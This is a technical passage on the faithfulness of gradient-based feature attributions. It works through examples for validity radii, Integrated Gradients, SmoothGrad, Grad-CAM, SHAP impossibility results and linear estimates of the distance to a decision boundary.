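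The radius also depends on which output is differentiated. In a logistic regression with one feature of weight 1, the logit has no curvature, so the sign of its score gives the correct direction for a change of any size. The second derivative of the probability is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is at most about 0.096 in absolute value. At an input with p = 0.5, the probability's score is 0.25, so its radius is 2·0.25/0.096, or about 5.2. The sign of this score is also correct at any distance, because the probability rises with the logit, but the radius guarantees it only up to 5.2. When only the direction matters in a two-class problem, the logit may therefore give the more useful guarantee.

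Radii for single features don't cover joint changes. Take f = x1 + x2 − 10·x1·x2 at (0, 0), where both scores are 1. Raising either feature alone raises f at any distance, but raising both by 0.3 lowers f by 0.3. For a step along a direction u of length 1, the rule becomes

length of step < 2|∇f · u|/M

where M must now bound the second derivative along u. In the diagonal direction, ∇f · u is √2 and the second derivative is −10, so the radius is about 0.28, which corresponds to an increase of 0.2 in each feature. At exactly that point f returns to its starting value.

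### A radius for ReLU networks

A bound on second derivatives doesn't help with the logits of a ReLU network, because their second derivatives are 0 inside each linear piece and don't exist at the edges, where the gradient jumps. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) instead compute how far the input can move before any hidden unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant up to that distance.

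With the current on–off pattern, the number s_j that enters each hidden unit j is a linear function of the input. The unit switches where s_j reaches 0, which is a flat surface at a distance of |s_j| divided by the length of the gradient of s_j. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances over all hidden units:

radius = min over j of |s_j| / |∇s_j|

In a deeper layer, the linear formula for s_j holds only while the earlier units keep their states. Taking the minimum ensures that no earlier unit switches within the radius, so the formula holds there.

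The earlier example of a ReLU network that returns the larger of two positive features can be built with two hidden units, as max(0, x2) + max(0, x1 − x2). At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 0). The first unit's input is 1 and has a gradient of length 1, so the sample is at a distance of 1 from where that unit switches. The second unit's input is 2 and has a gradient of length √2, which gives a distance of about 1.41. The certified radius is the smaller distance, 1. Within that radius, x2 has no effect on the output, as its score of 0 implies. If x2 falls below 0, the first unit switches off, and further decreases raise the output.

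Lee and colleagues' radius is a lower bound on the distance over which the gradient stays the same, because a hidden unit can switch without changing the gradient of the network's output. A feature's effect can keep the same sign even further, across many linear pieces with different slopes. Computing the radius requires the gradient of every hidden unit, which Lee and colleagues obtain with a number of forward passes proportional to the number of features.

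A user who already has a particular change d in mind can use a check that takes less computation. The set of inputs with a given on–off pattern is convex, so if x and x + d have the same pattern, every point on the line between them has it too. One forward pass at x + d is then enough to confirm that the logits change exactly as the gradient implies. Convexity also lets the user cover all changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most ε by testing an increase and a decrease of ε in each feature separately, which takes 40 points for 20 features. Allowing every feature to change by up to ε at the same time would require testing all the corners of a box, of which there are more than a million for 20 features.

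In practice, these guarantees often hold only over a short distance. Lee and colleagues observe that the derivatives of deep networks are generally unstable, and they distinguish this from vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are small input changes that alter the prediction. The radius concerns only the gradient's stability, which its size does not determine.

### When the derivative is zero

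Where the score is 0, the validity radius is also 0, and the derivative guarantees no direction of change at any distance. The function may have a turning point there, be flat, or rise on both sides of the point, as φ(x³) does at 0.

At A, z has a turning point along the feature x1. The score of x1 is 0, but changing x1 by h in either direction raises z by h². The second derivative along x1 is 2, so it captures the effect that the first derivative misses. Neither a positive nor a negative score would be faithful, because increasing x1 has the same effect on z as decreasing it by the same amount.

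Baehrens and colleagues discuss a case in which every derivative is zero. In their example, three clusters lie in a row, and the middle one belongs to a different class. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is the zero vector, even though the horizontal feature, x1, alone determines the label.

Their remedy goes back to what the gradient is meant to find, the short step of fixed length that most increases the probability of the other class. When the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, the leading term is the second-order one,

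½ · εᵀHε

where ε is the step and H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Among steps of a given length, this term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, and its eigenvalue is the factor.)

Suppose the logit for the outer class is x1² − 4, so that the class lies on both sides of the origin along x1. At (0, 0) the gradient is (0, 0), and the Hessian has 2 in the entry for x1 and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), which shows that x1 is the relevant feature. The eigenvector doesn't show whether to increase or decrease x1, because (−1, 0) is equally valid. This is correct, since a change in either direction leads toward the outer class.

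The remedy applies only if the whole gradient is zero, so it doesn't help at A. The gradient of z there is (0, 1), and the first-order term would still assign all the importance to x2 and none to x1. Yet changing x1 by slightly more than 2 makes the label positive, whereas x2 has to rise by more than 4. Checking each feature's second derivative as well as its first would detect x1's effect.

The largest eigenvalue can also belong to an irrelevant feature. Suppose the probability of the other class has a local peak in x1 at the input and does not depend on x2. Its Hessian then has one negative eigenvalue and one equal to 0, and the larger one, 0, belongs to x2. Choosing the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value would avoid this mistake. In a two-class ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logit are zero inside every linear piece, so the Hessian of the probability is zero there wherever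 its gradient is zero.

Where a classifier's output is flat around a point, its derivatives of every order are zero there, so no formula built from them can identify a feature. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that neither the gradient nor the Hessian gives a meaningful explanation in such regions. Besides widening the Gaussians in their Parzen-window method, they mention distances to the boundary as a possible alternative, which they expect to require a lot of computation. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, has an axiom meant to rule out zero scores for features whose change between the two affects the output.

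### Scores that lack the local guarantee

Potyka and colleagues test their definitions on logistic regression models and multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks made of fully connected layers. They find that popular attribution methods can be unfaithful even in the favourable setting of continuous data and differentiable classifiers. One of these methods is SHAP, which scores a feature by averaging the effect of replacing feature values with values from reference data.

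Logistic regression is a revealing test because the weights give the true direction of every effect. SHAP scores can have the wrong sign even here, for a reason that follows from two of the method's properties. SHAP is complete, with the average output on the reference data serving as the baseline output. It is also linear, which means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For the logit of a logistic regression, the score of feature i must then be

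w_i · (x_i − average of x_i)

SHAP gives a feature with a positive weight a negative score whenever the feature's value is below average, which happens for about half of all inputs if its distribution is symmetric. The negative score is correct as an explanation of why this input's logit differs from the average. It is wrong only as a prediction of what would happen if the feature increased, so the error is due more to the difference between attribution and sensitivity than to a defect in SHAP.

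The same formula produces both kinds of mistake in the small classifier z. At (−1, 0), with A as the baseline, any complete and linear method gives x1 a score of 1, although increasing x1 slightly would lower z. At B, with (−1, 0) as the baseline, the score of x1 is 0, although z rises there at a rate of 2.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize such examples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near x, for instance that the output increases with a feature or that it decreases. They judge the user's decision rule by its worst-case accuracy under each hypothesis. For complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

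In the simplest case, with one feature, completeness forces the score to be f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline data. Raising or lowering f further from x, where some of the baseline data lie, can therefore give the score any value without changing f near x. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this, so it covers ReLU networks of reasonable size but not linear models.

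This is a worst-case result, and a trained network need not resemble the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to gradient scores for infinitesimal changes, because these scores don't depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere. It does apply for changes of a fixed size, since a flexible model can have any slope at x and the opposite slope a short distance away. For such changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly at changed inputs.

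### Discrete and continuous data

Potyka and colleagues argue that gradient scores fail mainly on discrete data. The argument has some merit. If a feature records whether a word occurs in an email, its only values are 0 and 1, but a derivative describes the effect of small changes, which are impossible for that feature. In the classifier z, if x1 could only be 0 or 1, the score of x1 at A would be 0, even though the only possible change to x1 would raise z by 1.

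The difficulty also arises with continuous features, as in the changing sign in φ(x²) and the zero gradient in the middle of three clusters. Lee and colleagues treat unstable derivatives as a problem of continuous neighbourhoods and study it on images and time series. None of this contradicts Potyka and colleagues' claim of local faithfulness, which is about small enough changes. But that claim does not help a user who wants to know the effect of a larger change.

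A derivative can still be informative when a feature is discrete. If the logit is linear in a word's presence, the derivative gives the exact effect on the logit of adding the word. Pixels in an ordinary digital image take only 256 values, but a step of one level is so small that it may well fall within the validity radius. Whether the score has the right sign depends on the size of the change compared with 2|g|/M, and switching a binary feature from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1 that the user can't make smaller.

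## Scores built from derivatives: gradient × input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient gives the effect of small changes at one input, and the saliency map it produces for an image is often noisy. Four popular methods compute other scores from derivatives. They differ in where they take the derivatives and how they use them.

| Method | Calculation | Where it takes derivatives | Question |
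|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | each feature's value times its derivative | at the input | What would each feature contribute if the classifier were linear, with this gradient everywhere? |
| Integrated Gradients | each feature's distance from a baseline times its average derivative | on the line from the baseline to the input | How does the change in output since the baseline divide among the features? |
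| SmoothGrad | average gradient over noisy copies of the input | in a cloud of points around the input | How sensitive is a blurred version of the classifier? |
| Grad-CAM | internal feature maps, weighted by averaged derivatives | at an internal layer, for the given input | Which places in the image support the class? |

### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's own value:

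s_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient × input takes one backward pass, plus one multiplication per feature. In a linear model, a coefficient times a feature's value is that feature's contribution to the output, as in the example of the two investments. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as a deep network's natural counterpart to the coefficients, which makes the product a reasonable starting point for attribution.

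At C, where the features are (2, 1) and the gradient of z is (4, 1), the scores are (8, 1). They sum to 9, but z rises by only 5 between the origin and C. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the slope at C, as if the slope were the same all the way from the origin. For x1, this gives 4 × 2 = 8, but x1² rises by only 4.

The gradient × input scores add up to the output for a ReLU network without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums). Doubling the input doubles the output of such a network, so the output equals ∇f · x on each linear piece. The network that returns the larger of two positive features has scores of (3, 0) at (3, 1), which add up to its output of 3. A bias breaks the equality. For example, max(0, x1 − 1) has a slope of 1 and an output of 2 at x1 = 3, but gradient × input gives 3.

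Multiplying by the input removes the gradient's dependence on units, since 4 per metre × 2 metres and 0.04 per centimetre × 200 centimetres are both 8. But the result depends on where the scale has its zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They also warn that these maps may look sharper partly because of edges in the photograph itself.

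### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, replaces the gradient at the input with the average gradient on the straight line from a baseline x' to the input:

s_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The points on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to C are (2α, α). The gradient of z at these points is (4α, 1), which averages (2, 1) along the line. Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 1, gives scores of (4, 1). They sum to 5, which is exactly the rise in z from the baseline to C.

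In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by dividing the line into m equal steps and averaging the gradients taken at the end of each step. With 20 steps, x1 gets 4.2 at C instead of 4. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give exactly 4, because this gradient changes at a constant rate along the line. They find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and adding steps if they don't.

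By the chain rule, f changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i as the input moves along the line. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x'), so the scores sum to that difference. This property is called completeness. It also holds for ReLU networks, because the points where the derivative doesn't exist take up no length on a typical line.

Averaging over the line also helps where a classifier has levelled off. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives a closed form for models that apply one function to a weighted sum of the features, such as logistic regression. For these models, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output among the features in proportion to w_i(x_i − x'_i), where w_i is the feature's weight and x'_i is its baseline value. For example, if the logit is x1 + x2 and the input is (4, 2), the probability is 0.998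 and both of its derivatives are about 0.0025. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5, Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of about 0.33 and 0.17.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue from axioms because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. For example, when an experimenter deletes high-scoring pixels, the output may fall only because the network was not trained on such images. Under their first axiom, Sensitivity(a), if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

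Plain gradients violate the sensitivity axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues' example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the change in input, 2, by the average slope between the two points, ½, and gives 1. Any complete method satisfies the axiom, because the one feature that changed must account for the whole change in output.

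Sensitivity(a) is a requirement on attributions, so violating it is not a fault in a score meant to measure sensitivity. A score of 0 at x = 2 correctly implies that small changes there have no effect. The axiom also applies only when the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different outputs.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Gradients satisfy it, and so does Integrated Gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two functions that are equal for every input:

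f = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

g = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) at (3, 1) for both f and g. DeepLIFT, which replaces the derivative at each unit with the unit's change in output from the baseline divided by its change in input, gives different scores for the two. In f, the input of the outer unit rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so x1 gets 3 × ½ = 1.5. In g, the output of the inner unit for x1 rises by 2 and the outer ratio is 1, so x1 gets 2. The scores differ because DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios layer by layer as if they obeyed the chain rule, and ratios of finite changes do not.

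The methods are still closely related. According to the summary in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients multiply a modified gradient by the input's distance from a baseline, while gradient × input and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation multiply by the input itself.

Two further axioms are linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores) and Sensitivity(b), or dummy (a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets 0). Averaging derivatives along any smooth route from baseline to input, not just the straight line, satisfies all of these axioms. The route doesn't affect the scores for z, because each feature has its own term. For x1·x2, if we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising one feature at a time, the feature raised second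 gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike.

This does not prove that Integrated Gradients is the one correct method, as they acknowledge. Averaging over all the orders in which features can change also satisfies the axioms. For min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), that method gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. They consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

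*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps only linearity from the list of axioms, calling completeness and sensitivity intuitive but overly restrictive. It builds scores up from simple functions whose explanation seems indisputable. It also shows that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. This is plausible because if a classifier always outputs 5, no feature affects the output and every score should be 0, but without a baseline the scores would have to sum to the output, 5.

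None of the axioms involves the classifier's training data. Suppose x1 is a useful signal plus some noise, x2 records the same noise, and the classifier computes x1 − x2. Then x2 is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it removes the noise from x1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* faults gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP for giving such variables non-zero scores. These scores correctly reflect that the classifier responds to x2, and they mislead only readers who infer that x2 is associated with the class.

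### How much depends on the baseline

With (−2, 1) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) at C. Only x1 differs between the two points, and its derivative, 2·x1, runs from −4 to 4 along the line between them and averages 0. The scores satisfy completeness: they sum to 0, and z is 1 at both ends. But along the line z falls to −3 at (0, 1), where the label is negative, and then rises back to 1. These changes cancel, so the score for x1 doesn't show them.

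For classifiers in general, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near 0 and conveys no signal, such as a black image or, for text, zeros in place of the word vectors. An output near 0 isn't enough because a picture of a microscope could be changed imperceptibly until its "elephant" output was 0, and scores computed with that picture as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope. Any point on the decision boundary has a logit of 0, but the scores depend on which point is used. At C, the baseline (0, 4) gives scores of (4, −3), while (2, 0) gives (0, 1). A black baseline also brings back the problem of the black ball, since black pixels are identical to the baseline and therefore score 0.

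In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show that even the way a feature is recorded can affect its score. They add a constant m to every input and subtract w · m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w lists the unit's weights. The adjusted network then gives each shifted input the same output as the original network gave the unshifted one. Recording u = x1 + 2 instead of x1 does the same for the small classifier. The logit becomes (u − 2)² + x2 − 4, and the coordinates of C become (4, 1).

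| Scores at C | Using x1 | Using u = x1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (8, 1) | (16, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved with the data | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits, after shifting the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Plain gradient maps stayed the same, but maps from gradient × input changed, as did maps from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts too. When they added a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the maps with this baseline also changed, and the pattern appeared in them.

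They conclude that a trustworthy method should be insensitive to such shifts. When Integrated Gradients is sensitive to them, the cause is the rule for choosing the baseline, not the formula. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists an axiom, affine scale invariance, under which the scores stay the same if the user shifts and stretches the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match. The last row of the table is an example. In practice, the user still has to know which recorded value means "nothing there", and for many features no value does.

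### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad uses the neighbourhood of the input instead of a line to a baseline. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results:

s = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ε_k), where each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the noise in saliency maps comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked identical to a human, and found that the derivatives for one pixel changed substantially although the label stayed the same. For their image network, adding noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and averaging over more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye and acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might accurately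 reflect what the network does.

With many samples, SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. Define a blurred classifier whose output at x is the average of f over the noisy copies of x. Because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, its gradient is

∇ E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)]

where E stands for the average over the noise. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of the blurred classifier. For z, blurring with σ = 1 replaces x1² by x1² + 1, which raises the logit by 1 everywhere and leaves the gradient alone. At A the result is (0, 1), the same as the plain gradient.

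Averaging the squared derivatives gives different scores. At A, the derivative with respect to x1 is 2ε, which has an average of 0 but an average square of 4, so the scores become (4, 1). They show that x1 matters near A, which the gradient doesn't, but they no longer give a direction and aren't the gradient of the blurred classifier. The same is true of averaging absolute values, which gives about (1.6, 1). Displaying SmoothGrad as absolute values therefore requires averaging before removing the signs. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, where an object can be darker or lighter than its background, and signed values useful for digits that are always white.

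SmoothGrad can remove the effect of the rapid ripple from the earlier example, 0.01·sin(1000·x1), which raised the score of x1 at A from 0 to 10. Blurring with σ = 0.01 flattens the ripple almost completely, so the true SmoothGrad score of x1 is again 0. However, the sampled derivatives still range from −10 to 10, so the average of 50 samples is typically off by about 1, as much as the score of x2. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

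Blurring can also erase or reverse a real effect, because the choice of σ determines what size of change SmoothGrad describes. The function x³ − x has a gradient of −1 at 0, and small increases in x lower it. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad gives 2, which has the right sign for increases larger than 1 but the wrong sign for smaller ones.

Some noisy copies also fall outside the range of possible inputs. For example, a black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting disturbance "inherent noise", measures it by the probability of drawing an impossible value, and reports proportions as high as 12.6% for saliency maps. It proposes adapting the sampling to the valid range.

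### SmoothGrad as a fitted linear model

LIME needs no derivatives. It samples inputs around x, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and one form of LIME converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows.

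Their version, C-LIME, is for continuous features. It draws samples from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Unlike standard LIME, it doesn't sort feature values into bins, weight samples by their distance from x, or penalise complicated explanations.

The proof uses Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. If the noise is independent across features, the least-squares slope for feature i is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by σ². By the lemma, this covariance equals σ² times the average derivative, so the slope equals the average derivative, which is the SmoothGrad score. At B with unit noise, x1 = 1 + ε, so x1² = 1 + 2ε + ε². The covariance of x1² with ε is 2, so the fitted slope is 2, the same as the average derivative.

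Agarwal and colleagues state the equivalence theorem for any function, but Stein's lemma fails for functions that jump. For example, a label that switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has a derivative of 0 everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at that point, while a linear model fitted around it with unit noise has a slope of about 0.4. The equivalence covers the logits and probabilities of ordinary neural networks, which are continuous, but for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier only the fitted linear model is informative.

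In experiments on small networks trained on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same explanations from about 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. SmoothGrad's explanations stabilized with fewer samples than those of C-LIME, which has to infer slopes from outputs. The experiments used at most 15 features, so they are weak evidence about images with thousands of pixels. For such images, the theoretical bounds suggest that C-LIME may need many more samples than SmoothGrad, because its bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, while SmoothGrad's grows only with the logarithm.

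### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

A convolutional network turns an image into successive layers of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that indicates how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps an ear or a wheel, is present at each location. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes derivatives with respect to the maps in the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer detects complex patterns but still preserves their locations.

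Write y for the logit of the chosen class and A^k_ij for the value of map k at row i and column j. Grad-CAM first averages the derivatives over all N places in each map, then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

α_k = (1/N) Σ ∂y/∂A^k_ij, summed over i and j

L_ij = max(0, Σ α_k · A^k_ij), summed over k

The maximum removes places that count against the class. Enlarging L to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

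Suppose the image has two places, left and right, and the layer has two maps with values (3, 0) and (1, 2). If y is twice the average of the first map minus the average of the second, its derivatives are 1 at both places of the first map and −0.5 at both places of the second. The left then scores 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the right scores 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1. Taking the maximum with 0 changes the right's score to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the left.

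Averaging the derivatives is justified in networks where y is a weighted sum of the maps' averages, as in this example. The derivative is then the same at every place in a map, and α_k is proportional to the map's weight in the sum. For these networks, Grad-CAM agrees up to a constant factor with Class Activation Mapping, an older method that works only for them. In other networks, averaging can assign credit wrongly. If y is the larger of the two values in a single map (3, 1), the derivatives are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and scores the two places 1.5 and 0.5, although a small change to the second value has no effect on y.

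A bright area over a cat's head in the heatmap means that patterns favouring "cat" are present there. It doesn't show whether brightening the fur would raise or lower the logit, because the calculation contains no derivative with respect to any pixel, and L_ij adds together the activations of many patterns, each of which depends on a whole patch of the image. The heatmap therefore marks places in the image and doesn't give a direction in input space. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the positive areas as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the class score, which the calculation doesn't support. The grid is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks they mainly used.

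Users often want an explanation that points to a region of the image. To test Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright segment of its heatmap. With one VGG network, the localisation error for the top prediction was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for saliency maps made from pixel gradients, though the saliency maps went through a different clean-up step.

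To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heatmap by a map from guided backpropagation, which modifies the derivative. On the backward pass, it zeroes the signal at every ReLU unit that is switched off, as an ordinary derivative does, and also at any ReLU unit where the signal is negative. For f = max(0, x1) − max(0, x2) at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0) because the signal reaching the second unit is −1. It scores x2 as zero even though raising x2 from 0 to 1 with x1 = 1 lowers f from 1 to 0, so it violates Sensitivity(a) and lacks the gradient's local guarantee. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, but prone to failure on images with uniform backgrounds. The sharpness may come more from the image than from the decision, which randomisation tests can check.

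### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Users often treat attribution scores as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values, the kind of score SHAP computes, as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their impossibility theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with SHAP, is about this kind of inference.

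It covers complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and allows the baseline to be a distribution instead of a single input. As explained earlier for SHAP, linearity here concerns only sums of single-feature functions.

From the scores, the user must decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to feature j within a distance δ of the input x, such as "rises with the feature" and "falls with it". The theorem makes two assumptions:

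- The baseline distribution has some of its mass outside the interval from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, though within the range that the feature can take.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either description inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Two models illustrate the one-feature case. The input is 0, the baseline is 2 and δ = 0.5. One model rises with slope 1 from −0.5 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line to −1 at the baseline. The other has slope −1 from −0.5 to 0.5, then falls to −1 at the baseline. Both models return 0 at the input, so completeness gives both a score of 0 − (−1) = 1. With more features, the construction uses models that respond only to feature j, and linearity reduces them to this case.

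Bilodeau and colleagues measure a user's rule by how often it recognises the first description when it is true (specificity) and how often it recognises the second (sensitivity, in the statistician's sense), each for the least favourable model. Their result is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches the limit of 1 with ½ + ½, and always choosing the same answer reaches it with 1 + 0. The limit also applies to deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, and whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

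Plain gradients do better on small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that, for a small enough δ, a user can tell perfectly from the gradient whether the output changes by more than εδ or by less than εδ/2 within distance δ. For a rich class of models, this claim needs a bound on curvature. The functions 0 and K·x² both have a gradient of 0 at x = 0, but for any δ, a large enough K makes K·x² change by more than εδ. If second derivatives are at most M in size, δ = ε/(2M) is small enough, and the user can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the absolute value of the gradient exceeds 0.75ε. Complete and linear methods have no such guarantee, even for tiny δ.

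The polynomial models mentioned earlier, on which complete and linear methods fail on average, have the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. With a suitable baseline distribution, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the derivative with probability between 25% and 50%.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no better than chance on images. Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, probably because a feature's value minus its minimum is never negative, so the score has the same sign as the average slope. The image result is a reason not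 to rely on gradients for changes of this size, but it concerns single pixels, and gradients could still give useful information about larger areas.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem is unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously can't capture a model with many linear pieces. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups of features instead of single ones. But this account doesn't fit the theorem well. The counterexamples need only a few linear pieces, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores, whether or not they approximate the model.

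Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is too broad, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. A defender of the method can fairly reply that its purpose is to divide up a change in output, which it does. The theorem rules out only using a feature's share to infer the effect of changing that feature.

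Testing the model on changed inputs is reliable for that inference but can take many evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that may contain a watermark and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Detecting with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This number grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together.

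## What the gradient says about the nearest decision boundary

An input's label changes when the input crosses a decision boundary, so users often want to know how far away the boundary is and which features would have to change to reach it. Locating the boundary from a gradient score requires extrapolating from the slope at the input, which can get the distance, the direction or both wrong.

### A linear estimate of the distance

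Let m(x) be the margin of the predicted class over a rival class, which is 0 on the boundary between them. It falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient, at a rate equal to the gradient's length. If the gradient stayed the same all the way, the shortest step d to the boundary would be

d = −m(x)·∇m(x) / |∇m(x)|², with length m(x) / |∇m(x)|

With several rival classes, the user computes this length for each margin and takes the smallest.

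For the classifier z = x1² + x2 − 4, the margin is z where the label is positive and −z where it is negative. The true distance from a sample to the boundary is the minimum distance to the parabola z = 0. For example, the squared distance from A, the origin, to a point on the parabola is x1² + (4 − x1²)², which is smallest when x1² = 3.5.

| Point | Margin | Length of gradient | Estimated distance | True distance | Nearest boundary point |
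|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.94 | (±1.87, 0.5) |
| B (1, 0) | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.97 | (1.94, 0.24) |
| C (2, 1) | 1 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.26 | (1.75, 0.93) |

At A the estimated step goes along x2 to (0, 4), which is on the boundary but more than twice as far away as the two nearest boundary points. Those lie mostly along x1, the feature with a gradient score of 0. At B the estimated step overshoots the boundary and ends at (2.2, 0.6), where z is 1.44. The estimates at A and B are too long because the gradient grows on the way to the boundary, and the estimate at C is slightly too short because the gradient shrinks. The linear estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

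The error at B is almost entirely in the estimated distance. If a user evaluates the classifier at points along the gradient direction from B, the label changes at a distance of 0.99, close to the true distance of 0.97. This line search takes a few forward passes and works equally well at C, but it doesn't help at A, where the direction is wrong.

DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes that alter a label, applies the linear estimate repeatedly, recomputing the gradient after each step until the label changes. From A, it would go straight to (0, 4) and stop. The distance to any point with a different label is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but this bound can be loose.

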